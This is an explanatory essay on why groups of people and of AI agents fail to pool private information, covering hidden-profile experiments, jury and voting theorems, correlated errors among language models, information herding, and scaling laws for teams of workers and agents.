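Stasser and Titus asked students to read about three candidates for student president and then choose one in groups of four. The best candidate had eight good points and his rivals had four each. Groups chose him 83% of the time when every student had read everything, but 18% of the time when each student had read about only two of his good points. The students knew that other members might have different information, but they had handed back the descriptions and had to work from memory.

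According to Stasser and Titus, members mention only some of what they know, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each of the three people in the example has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact that everyone knows then comes up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, the group hears 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which makes the imbalance worse.

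Many later experiments produced the same pattern. In a 2012 meta-analysis of these experiments, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups discussed substantially more common information than unique information, and were less likely to find the right answer with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information (summarized in *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026).

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, estimated the size of the bias from studies of 901 groups. The correlation between whether everyone knew a fact and how much groups discussed it was 0.69, whereas equal attention to both kinds of fact would give about zero. They convert this to a gap of 1.38 standard deviations, though the usual formula gives about 1.9. Teams that discussed more unshared information also performed better, with a correlation of 0.50. Winquist and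 Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, studied groups of three who had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### Paying everyone for the same choice

Stasser and Titus's students didn't fully share a goal. Even with complete information, a third of them initially preferred another candidate, presumably because they valued different things. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes removed this difference in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by replacing the descriptions with good, neutral and bad ratings, and paying every group member the same amount, based on the chosen candidate's ratings.

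In the first experiment, each candidate had 16 ratings. Groups working from memory found the best candidate in 2 of 18 attempts, worse than guessing. Members remembered only a third of the ratings they had seen, so they had too little to pool. Groups that kept their notes found the best candidate all 12 times. Practice may have helped, since the rounds with notes came last, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

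The second experiment had only seven ratings per candidate. Members saw four of the seven and correctly remembered 85% of what they saw. If they had shared everything they remembered, groups should have found the best candidate 78% of the time. They did so 35% of the time, barely better than guessing.

But members hadn't simply forgotten the rest. They misremembered 12.7% of the ratings, for instance by recalling a good one as bad. In one round, where a good rating earned each member $2 and a bad one cost $1, the two main candidates looked like this:

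| | Best candidate | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that everyone saw | 3 bad | 3 good |
| Ratings that only one member saw | 4 good | 4 bad |
| Value judging by what one member saw | −$1 | $5 |
| True value | $5 | $2 |

If only one member saw a good rating of the best candidate and she remembers it as bad, his apparent value falls to $2, the same as the rival's. If mistakes are independent, there is only a 34% chance that members make no mistakes about the eight private ratings. Mistakes about shared ratings do less damage because other members can correct them, and groups corrected 124 of 141 such mistakes.

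In 21 of the 26 failures, a mistake about a private rating may have kept the group from choosing the best candidate. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded 67% of the time if they had corrected private mistakes as often as shared ones. That would have prevented about half of the failures, though the estimate comes from only 40 decisions by 32 students. The study also suggests a more charitable reason why groups spend so long on what everyone knows. They may have conflicting memories to sort out.

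A single unlimited mind would have chosen correctly every time, so the loss passes the two-part test for a coordination cost. But an ordinary person who had seen all 21 ratings would also misremember some of them and have nobody to correct the mistakes, so some of the loss comes from human error rather than from working in a group.

### Three explanations

In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) had participants decide alone rather than in a group discussion. Each participant received partial information about a hiring decision, then read the record of a discussion in which a group had exchanged all its facts. When the partial information was misleading, most participants still missed the right answer. In a second experiment, the researchers traced this to participants evaluating the facts in favour of the preference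 they had already formed.

There are now three explanations for why groups miss hidden profiles, and they predict different things:

| Why groups fail | Does a complete exchange of facts help? | What else should help? |
|---|---|---|
| Members mostly mention what everyone knows | Yes, it should solve the problem | Prompting members for every fact |
| Nobody can correct mistakes about private facts | Only if the facts are accurate | Written notes, or a second person who knows each fact |
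| Members discount facts that go against their first preference | Not much | Fixed rules for scoring the facts |

The third explanation does not easily account for the results from the groups with notes. In one of those rounds, 88% of members initially preferred the same inferior candidate, yet every group chose the best one. However, ratings with a dollar value leave much less room for biased judgement than a hiring decision does.

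The paid experiments are also a weak test of the first explanation. Every group had a checklist of all the characteristics, which probably prompted members to mention facts they would otherwise have left out. In the second experiment, 93% of groups chose the candidate who scored best on their own checklist, so these groups used what they remembered. Without a checklist, members may say much less. Some of that silence could come from incentive conflict, if people want to avoid the embarrassment of contradicting the majority.

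So each explanation probably holds in some conditions. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) review the research in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* and conclude that groups need to both discuss and process information more intensively and with less bias.

### Groups of AI agents

AI agents also miss hidden profiles, even though they have their facts in front of them as text, like the people who kept their notes, and have no careers to protect. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. After discussion, groups with the information divided among them were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the information.

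In one task, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City and East Town have shelter ready and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one more fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A huge fire has blocked the truck.

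Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town and leave only the road to North Hill. On three tasks like this, groups of people were right 39% of the time after a 15-minute chat, and groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 23% of the time. When individuals had all the facts from the start, people were right 60% of the time and agents 73%.

Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks with GPT-4.1. They kept a task only if agents usually solved it when given all the facts and usually failed when given only their own share. This guaranteed a wide gap between the two conditions before discussion, but the agents could still have closed it by talking.

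After discussion, some models came much closer than others to the score they reached with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67% after discussion and 98% with all the facts. A version of GPT-5 that did little reasoning fell 75 points short of its score with all the facts, and the small GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its skill at solving the tasks on its own reliably predicted how well it did in a group.

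The AI groups failed mainly because they didn't bring up the private facts. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues added everything each agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the first explanation well, since the agents could use the facts once they had them. Asking agents to share everything helped less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to 47% on the three tasks in the comparison with people. Telling agents that their information differed raised it to 37% on those tasks.

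Accuracy fell as groups grew, from 51% with three agents to 32% with four and 2% with seven, although each of the larger sizes had only five tasks. Some decline is inevitable if every agent holds a fact that the group needs. If each agent mentioned its fact 80% of the time, a group of three would hear every fact 51% of the time and a group of seven 21%. The actual decline was much steeper, so the agents in larger groups may also have been quicker to settle on the obvious answer.

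### Protocols that help

Li and colleagues also tested a short protocol in which, for two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The protocol doesn't tell agents that their information differs. On the same 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 4% to 74% for the smaller Flash-Lite version. The gain may be smaller on other tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Flash already scored 55% on the full benchmark without any protocol.

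Telling agents to disagree is less reliable. One dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. The evidence from people is mixed too. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups using a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. *Information sampling and group decision making* found that groups exchanged more information under an advocacy procedure than in unstructured discussion.

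Babu and colleagues instead used a controller to direct the discussion. After each message, the agents report how likely they think each answer is. The controller then picks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or offer new evidence, or it calls on one that has said little. The next table compares the simplest controller, which follows fixed rules, with agents that take turns.

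| Model | Taking turns | With a controller | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19% | 29% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 80% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% | 93% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 43% | 100% | 95% |
| Average of 12 models | 26% | 83% | 70% |

The problem hasn't disappeared with newer models. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model, solved fewer than half the tasks when agents took turns and all of them with the controller. Removing the controller's ability to call on agents that had said little reduced accuracy more than removing any other move.

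The controller's groups did far more computing than the agents with all the facts, because those agents had no discussion and the controller simulates every possible move before committing to one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that dividing the facts made the groups smarter than one agent with all of them. The controller's scores are also multiples of 1/45, which suggests that it was tested on only some of the 65 tasks.

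Real work usually involves more reading than HiddenBench does. For *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built tasks from contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and software code. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when the essential facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell another 19.9 points when members had to find their facts in longer documents.

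When a team has a lot of material, having everyone report what they know can hurt its performance. In one set of tax problems, some members held no essential facts but still had documents to read and report on, and their teams succeeded 21% of the time. When Park and colleagues deleted those members' messages and left the other messages unchanged, the success rate rose to 69%.

Asking for what the group needs may work better. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent an error code and another a manual with 16 or 64 entries. With messages limited to 64 tokens, pairs were right 100 times out of 100 when the agent with the code sent it first, but 74 times when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code. Asking first made no difference when a compact format let the whole manual fit in one message.

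Asking members for information works less well if nobody knows what to ask for. In Park and colleagues' finance tasks, coordinators often asked narrow questions, and members who held several essential facts reported only some of them. Simply telling each member it was their turn to contribute got more of these facts into the discussion.

None of this corrects a false private fact. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent in each group misleading information that the other agents' facts could refute. Groups answered 65% of questions correctly but identified the unreliable agent only 14% of the time, so the false information could still mislead them on a later question. Making agents resolve contradictions and check each shared fact before answering raised the identification rate about fourfold on average.

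Checking like this works only if someone else has relevant evidence, so Lightle and colleagues recommend deliberately giving some information to more than one member. In their second experiment, when equal numbers of members remembered a shared rating correctly and incorrectly, groups chose the correct version 14 times out of 19. At that rate, showing each private rating to a second member would reduce mistakes from 12.7% to about 7%. But each member would then have more to remember, and in the first experiment, where members saw 30 ratings instead of 12, they remembered only a third.

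## Can a group with one goal find the right answer by voting?

A vote combines members' opinions without anyone having to explain what they know. The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785, describes how accurate a majority should be on a question with two possible answers. If every member has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

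| Members | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 51% | If each is right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 74% | almost 0% |

In Condorcet's jury theorem, the jurors all have the same interests, but each has incomplete information about whether the defendant is guilty (Acemoglu, *Political Economy Lecture 3*, 2017). When group members differ in ability, the theorem compares the majority with the average member (Miller, *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, 1996). The best member may still do better alone than the majority does.

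### A vote matters only when the others are split

The theorem also assumes that members vote for whatever their own evidence favours. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that this may not be rational, even when members share a goal.

Suppose three engineers vote on whether to launch a rocket that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Each engineer has a 60% chance of noticing a warning sign if the rocket is faulty, and a 10% chance of a false alarm if it is sound. Launching a faulty rocket and stopping a sound one are equally bad.

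An engineer who notices nothing puts the chance of a fault at 31%, so her evidence favours launching. But her vote changes the result only if her two colleagues disagree. If they vote on their own evidence, exactly one of them must then have seen a warning, which raises the chance of a fault to 54%. She should therefore vote to stop, and if all three reason this way, they will never launch a rocket.

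| How the engineers vote under majority rule | Chance of the right decision |
|---|---|
| All three vote on their own evidence | 81.0% |
| One always votes to stop, and the others vote on their own evidence | 82.5% |
| All three always vote to stop | 50.0% |
| One mind with all three observations decides | 83.3% |

Andrew McLennan pointed out in 1998 that when voters share a goal, their best combination of strategies is also an equilibrium, meaning nobody can improve the result by changing only her own strategy. This condition is person-by-person optimality applied to voting. So if voting on one's own evidence works well, as in Condorcet's theorem, some equilibrium works at least as well.

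The engineers still have to find that equilibrium. The second row of the table is the best they can do under majority rule, but it requires three identical engineers to agree on which of them will ignore her evidence. It is also an equilibrium for all three to always vote to stop, because none of them can change the result by voting differently. Changing the rule so that one vote is enough to stop works better. Each engineer can then vote on her own evidence, and the group does as well as the single mind.

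### Why unanimity can convict the innocent

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that requiring a unanimous vote to convict can make juries more likely to convict innocent defendants, even though the rule seems to protect them. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, which suggests that most of them have evidence of guilt. A juror with evidence of innocence may then decide that his own evidence is probably misleading and vote to convict.

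Suppose twelve jurors each have evidence that is right 80% of the time. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

| Rule and voting strategy | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone votes on his own evidence | almost 0% | 93% |
| Unanimity, everyone follows the same equilibrium strategy | 14% | 37% |
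| Seven votes convict, everyone votes on his own evidence | 0.4% | 2% |

In equilibrium under the unanimity rule, a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict 81% of the time. As jurors are added, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises towards 16%. Overall, the twelve jurors are right less than 75% of the time, while one juror deciding alone would be right 80% of the time.

McLennan's argument applies here too. The jurors would do better if eleven of them always voted to convict and left the decision to the twelfth. This is also an equilibrium, but it ignores eleven jurors' evidence. Real jurors also talk before they vote, which could solve the problem if they share a goal, although groups often fail to discuss what only one member knows.

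### What a yes or no leaves out

A vote doesn't convey how strong a member's evidence is. Suppose one member of a group of three has a clue that is right 95% of the time, and the other two have clues that are right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 82% of the time. A single mind with all three clues would be right 95% of the time. It would always follow the strong clue, because odds of 19 to 1 outweigh the combined odds of 2.25 to 1 from the two weak clues.

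The group can avoid this loss by weighting each vote by the logarithm of its odds of being right. This works if the clues are independent and the members know how reliable they are. It takes only a little more communication than an ordinary vote.

### When members make the same mistakes

Independent errors tend to cancel out, but shared errors don't. Suppose *n* estimates are equally accurate, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, *ρ*. The average of all the estimates is then as accurate as the average of

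*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. This is the effective number of estimates, and it can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation | Effective number from 10 estimates | From 1,000 | From any number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand estimates are worth only about five independent ones, and a million are worth hardly any more.

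The formula describes averages, and majority votes need a slightly different analysis. Suppose each member gets ordinary questions right 70% of the time and trick questions right 20% of the time, and 20% of the questions are trick questions. Each member is then right 60% of the time overall, as in the first column of the jury table. But a majority vote in a very large group gets every ordinary question right and every trick question wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%.

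*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such cases, the majority still converges on the truth, though more slowly than it would if members' errors were independent.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates this limit for a common statistical model in which a hidden, normally distributed score determines each vote. If each member is right with probability *α* and the scores have correlation *ρ*, the error rate of a very large majority is

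Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*)/√*ρ*)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. If *α* is 0.6 and *ρ* is 0.2, the majority is wrong 29% of the time, however many members vote.

### How much do language models' errors overlap?

Answers sampled from one language model can vary and still share an error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 rough-estimation questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A model's answers to a given question varied independently around the same wrong value. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

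Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the members' shared error essentially unchanged. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that used only one model, though no combination beat the most accurate model.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Models from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies.

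Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have been worth four to six independent votes, compared with just over two for the nine models. This comparison favours people, because the "right" answer was whatever most people in the same pool had chosen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a larger gap in forecasting, where the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

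Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, is more optimistic about mixing models. In one test, a model wrote twelve answers to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Its most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, while the answer favoured by a panel of four different models was right 56.7% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points and not statistically significant. Liu attributes the smaller gain to models giving the same wrong answers more often in science than in mathematics.

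The next table uses the formula to put these correlations on the same scale.

| Whose errors | Correlation | Effective number from 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One model, rough estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different models, rough estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| One model, reasoning problems (Liu) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Models from different families, reasoning problems (Liu) | 0.47 | 2.1 |
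| Different models, judging sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Different models, forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3.1 to 7.7 |

These correlations depend partly on the questions, since even models that reason quite differently will tend to fail on the same ones if some are much harder than others. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why they choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, and more often if they were more accurate. So although better models make fewer mistakes, those mistakes may not be more independent.

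In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this doesn't mean that the group knew the answers, because 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer about 98.7% of the time if each question had four options.

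Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised one model's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and the other's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it made a right answer less likely on 57% of questions for the first model and 66% for the second. As with the trick questions, voting made the models' most common mistakes more likely to be the final answer.

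It is hard to make one model's errors independent just by changing its instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each attempt at a competition mathematics problem a different problem-solving strategy did not achieve this. In Kohli's study, asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

Even a perfect method of choosing between models' answers fails when every answer is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on mathematics, programming and science questions without multiple-choice options, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as correlations between pairs of models would suggest.

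Shared errors are usually not a coordination cost under the two-part test. If a thousand copies share a false belief, a single mind with their combined knowledge would probably hold it too. The copies lose nothing by being separate, but their shared errors reduce the benefit of having a thousand of them.

### Who has to approve?

Instead of voting together, members can review a proposal one after another. In 1986, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organizations in which a project needs approval at every level with organizations in which a project rejected by one person can go to another. They showed that the way approvals are arranged affects which mistakes an organization makes.

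Suppose each reviewer passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, errors are independent, and half of all projects are good.

| Rule | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Average reviews per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% | 1 |
| Either of two may approve | 96% | 51% | 1.45 |
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% | 1.55 |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 22% | 2.37 |

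With two reviewers, the best rule depends on how much a bad project loses. If a good project earns 1 unit, letting either reviewer approve is better when a bad project loses less than about 0.76 units, and requiring both to approve is better above that. A venture fund that can lose only its stake might therefore let any partner approve an investment, while an airline might require two signatures before a plane flies. If extra reviews are free, requiring approval from two out of three reviewers is better than both of these rules when a bad project loses between about 0.22 and 2.03 units.

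These gains disappear if the reviewers always make the same mistakes, since every rule then passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Reviewers may also need to change their standards to suit the rule. When both must approve, a reviewer's decision matters only if the other approves, which is evidence that the project is good. Each should therefore be more lenient than when deciding alone.

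### Following those who went first

Members who act one after another can learn from earlier choices, but this can stop later members from revealing what they know. Suppose 1,000 people choose in turn between two options that are equally likely to be right, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They see all earlier choices but not the clues behind them, and anyone undecided follows his own clue.

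The first two people each follow their own clue. If both choose A, the third person should choose A even if his clue favours B, because two clues outweigh one. His choice therefore reveals nothing about his clue, so the fourth person is in the same position and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. Economists call this a herd. In this example, the herd is wrong 16% of the time, although a single mind with all 1,000 clues would almost never be wrong.

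A group with a shared goal could do better by agreeing on a different rule. If the first 31 people followed only their own clues and everyone else followed the majority of those 31, about 98% of people would choose correctly on average, up from 84%. The first 31 would be right less often than if they had copied each other, but the other 969 would benefit from their evidence.

Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, work out the best rule for a planner who values everyone's welfare but gives somewhat less weight to people who act later. The planner still lets herds form, because getting more information requires someone to make a choice that looks worse, and eventually the expected benefit to later people is too small to justify this. But the planner requires stronger evidence before letting a herd start, and the chance of a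 wrong herd falls to zero as the weight on later people approaches the weight on earlier ones.

Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a professor and a student who each choose between two research topics, H and L, only one of which is worthwhile. A right choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Each person has private evidence that can at most double the odds in favour of H. The professor chooses first, and the student sees the professor's choice but not his evidence.

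If the initial chance of H is below one-third, no evidence could persuade a selfish professor to choose H, so the student learns nothing from his choice. A professor who cared only about the student would ignore his evidence only if the chance of H were below one-fifth. At one-fifth, the odds are 1 to 4, so the strongest possible evidence from both the professor and the student would only make the two topics equally likely.

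However, revealing evidence this way can hurt the professor much more than it helps a student. If the chance of H is one-quarter, the unselfish professor chooses H about 21% of the time. This lowers his own expected payoff by 0.104 and raises the student's by only 0.005, so about 21 students would have to learn from his choice to make up for his loss.

Smith and colleagues also find that, for many common kinds of evidence, people should lean against whichever option is already popular. The more likely an option seems, the stronger the private evidence someone should need before choosing it. Later people learn more from an unpopular choice because it is more surprising.

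All of this assumes people can communicate only through their choices. If each of the 1,000 people could also report his clue, which would take only one bit, he could choose whatever looked best to him without hiding his clue from the people after him.

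## How much faster does work go when workers are added?

A group that decides no better than one member may still finish its work sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of the work its members can do at the same time.

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, including 5 hours of steps that only one person can do at a time, such as writing the plan and assembling the finished parts. Ten workers can divide the other 95 hours, so they finish in 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, 6.9 times as fast as one worker. A thousand workers finish in 5.1 hours, 19.6 times as fast as one worker. No group can finish in less than 5 hours.

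In general, if a share σ of the work has to happen one step at a time, *N* workers need σ + (1 − σ)/*N* of the time that one worker needs. They are therefore faster by a factor of

1/(σ + (1 − σ)/*N*) = *N*/(1 + σ(*N* − 1))

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. As *N* grows, the gain approaches 1/σ, which is 20 when σ is 5%.

Only part of this limit is a coordination cost. A single mind that could act everywhere at once would still have to wait for a building's foundations to set before putting up the walls, but it wouldn't have to wait for a free radio channel to send a message. Amdahl's formula doesn't separate these two kinds of waiting, so we can't work out from a measured value of σ how much time better coordination could save.

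### Larger groups, larger problems

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. Suppose 100 workers spend 5% of each hour on steps that only one of them can do, and all work in parallel for the rest. In an hour they do 0.05 + 0.95 × 100 = 95.05 hours of one worker's work. For *N* workers who spend a share σ of their time on such steps, the total is σ + (1 − σ)*N*, which grows without limit as *N* increases.

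Gustafson's formula doesn't contradict Amdahl's, because σ is a share of the group's time in Gustafson's formula and a share of one worker's time in Amdahl's. The one-at-a-time steps take 3 minutes, which is 5% of the group's hour but only about 0.05% of the 95 hours one worker would need. With that smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives a gain of 95.

How much extra workers help with a larger job depends on whether the steps that must be done one at a time grow with it. Those steps may not grow when forecasters divide a weather map into smaller squares, but they do when one editor has to read every chapter of a longer book. Being able to do a larger job also doesn't help someone who needs the original one finished sooner.

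### When more workers slow the group down

Neither formula allows for a group that gets slower as it grows. The universal scalability law, which Gunther (2008) explains in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, does. It gives the gain from *N* workers as

C(*N*) = *N*/(1 + σ(*N* − 1) + κ*N*(*N* − 1))

Here σ measures contention, the waiting caused by several workers needing the same resource. The new term, κ, measures coherency cost, the work of keeping every worker's picture of the shared state up to date. Its effect is easier to see in the time the group takes, as a share of one worker's time:

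σ + (1 − σ)/*N* + κ(*N* − 1)

The first two terms are Amdahl's. The last grows with every new member, because each worker has to keep up with *N* − 1 others. One more worker saves about (1 − σ)/*N*² by sharing the load and adds κ in updates. The group is fastest when these are equal, at

*N* = √((1 − σ)/κ)

If σ is 0.05 and κ is 0.0005, output peaks at about 44 workers.

| Workers | Gustafson (the job grows too) | Amdahl (κ = 0) | Gunther (κ = 0.0005) |
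|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 44 | 41.9 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| 200 | 190 | 18.3 | 6.5 |
| 1,900 | 1,805 | 19.8 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, 200 workers get less done than ten, and 1,900 get no more done than one. Coherency cost mostly determines the best group size. Cutting κ to a tenth moves the peak to 138 workers and raises the maximum gain to 15.7. Halving σ leaves the peak at 44 workers but raises the gain there to 14.6.

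Gunther lists the kinds of work each term applies to. Many processors can search separate texts with almost no contention or coherency cost. Contention slows tasks that have to lock a file before using it. Online reservation systems have both contention and coherency costs because many users change the same records.

He also proves that the formula describes a repair shop with one repairman, where all the machines break down at once and each repair takes longer when more machines are waiting. That is the worst case for queueing, so workers who need the shared resource at different times could do better. The formula also assumes each worker has to keep up with all the others. If each had to keep up with only five colleagues, the last term would stop growing.

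### People on software projects

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. The existing staff have to train the newcomers, and a larger team has to communicate more. If everyone has to talk to everyone else, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five people, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty. Gunther compares his coherency term to Brooks's law.

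Whether new people delay a project depends on how much work is left. Suppose five programmers get five new colleagues and spend half their time for four weeks training them. The newcomers produce nothing during training, and afterwards each person produces 25% less than each of the original five did before, because the team is larger. A project with six weeks left would then take 6.7 weeks, but one with ten weeks left would take 9.3. Adding the five people saves time only if the project has more than eight weeks left when they join.

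In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 open-source projects on GitHub, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. Doubling a team's size was associated with a 22% to 30% drop in output per member, after they controlled for how many colleagues' code each person edited and the share of edits made to other people's code. Total output would still rise by 40% to 56%, which is evidence of diminishing returns, not of teams slowing down as they grow.

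Other studies have found that larger teams produce more per person. According to *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), one study found such gains in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though the gains began to shrink above ten members. Gote and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement between studies to poor samples. Only about 1.4% of the 125 million repositories in their source were original projects with enough collaboration to study.

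Their own result has a different weakness. They counted everyone who changed any code during a 42-week period as a team member, and many people contribute to an open-source project only once. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) describes core teams that write up to 90% of a project's code. If ten core members produce 10 units each and 90 visitors produce 0.1 each, the visitors lower average output from 10 units to 1.09, even if the core members are as productive as they were without them. People in larger teams may also put in less effort, which would be an incentive conflict rather than a coordination cost.

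### Timing teams of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents can give teams of different sizes the same job. Mieczkowski and colleagues timed their programming teams and counted failed tests. Each job had 20 parts. In the most divisible jobs, 18 of the parts were independent, and under Amdahl's law five agents could finish at most about 3.6 times as fast as one. In the least divisible, 16 parts depended on each other, and the limit was about 1.2 times.

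When the experimenters assigned the parts in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as one agent across all the jobs. When agents chose their own parts, the median was 0.88 times, slower than a single agent. Larger self-organizing teams used more tokens without getting any faster.

Fixed assignments had a drawback too, because agents that finished early couldn't take over work from slower ones. The slowest agent in a round typically finished 2.6 seconds after the average one, compared with 1.4 seconds when agents chose their own work. On the least divisible jobs, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent, on average, to finish 1.13 times as fast.

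### Dividing a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, asked whether a team of agents uses the same amount of computing more effectively than a single agent. They compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, keeping the tools and instructions the same throughout. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

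They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the others, agents reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. The next table gives the relative change in success rate from a single agent to each team, so +81% means that the rate rose from 35% to 63%.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
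|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial work was easy to divide. Three agents could separately study regulation and news, company filings, and the effects on operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. A single agent would look up a recipe, arrange the materials and craft the object. A team gave each step to a different agent, although only the crafting needed to be done separately.

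Agents on a team also used up their token budget talking to each other. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a team with both a coordinator and direct messages took 44.3. Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 670 per turn for the single agent and 110 for the team.

These results don't show that extra agents slow down a planning task. Kim and colleagues measured success rather than speed, and a slightly less accurate team may still finish sooner. The teams also had no extra computing, so a company that can afford ten times the computing faces a different choice.

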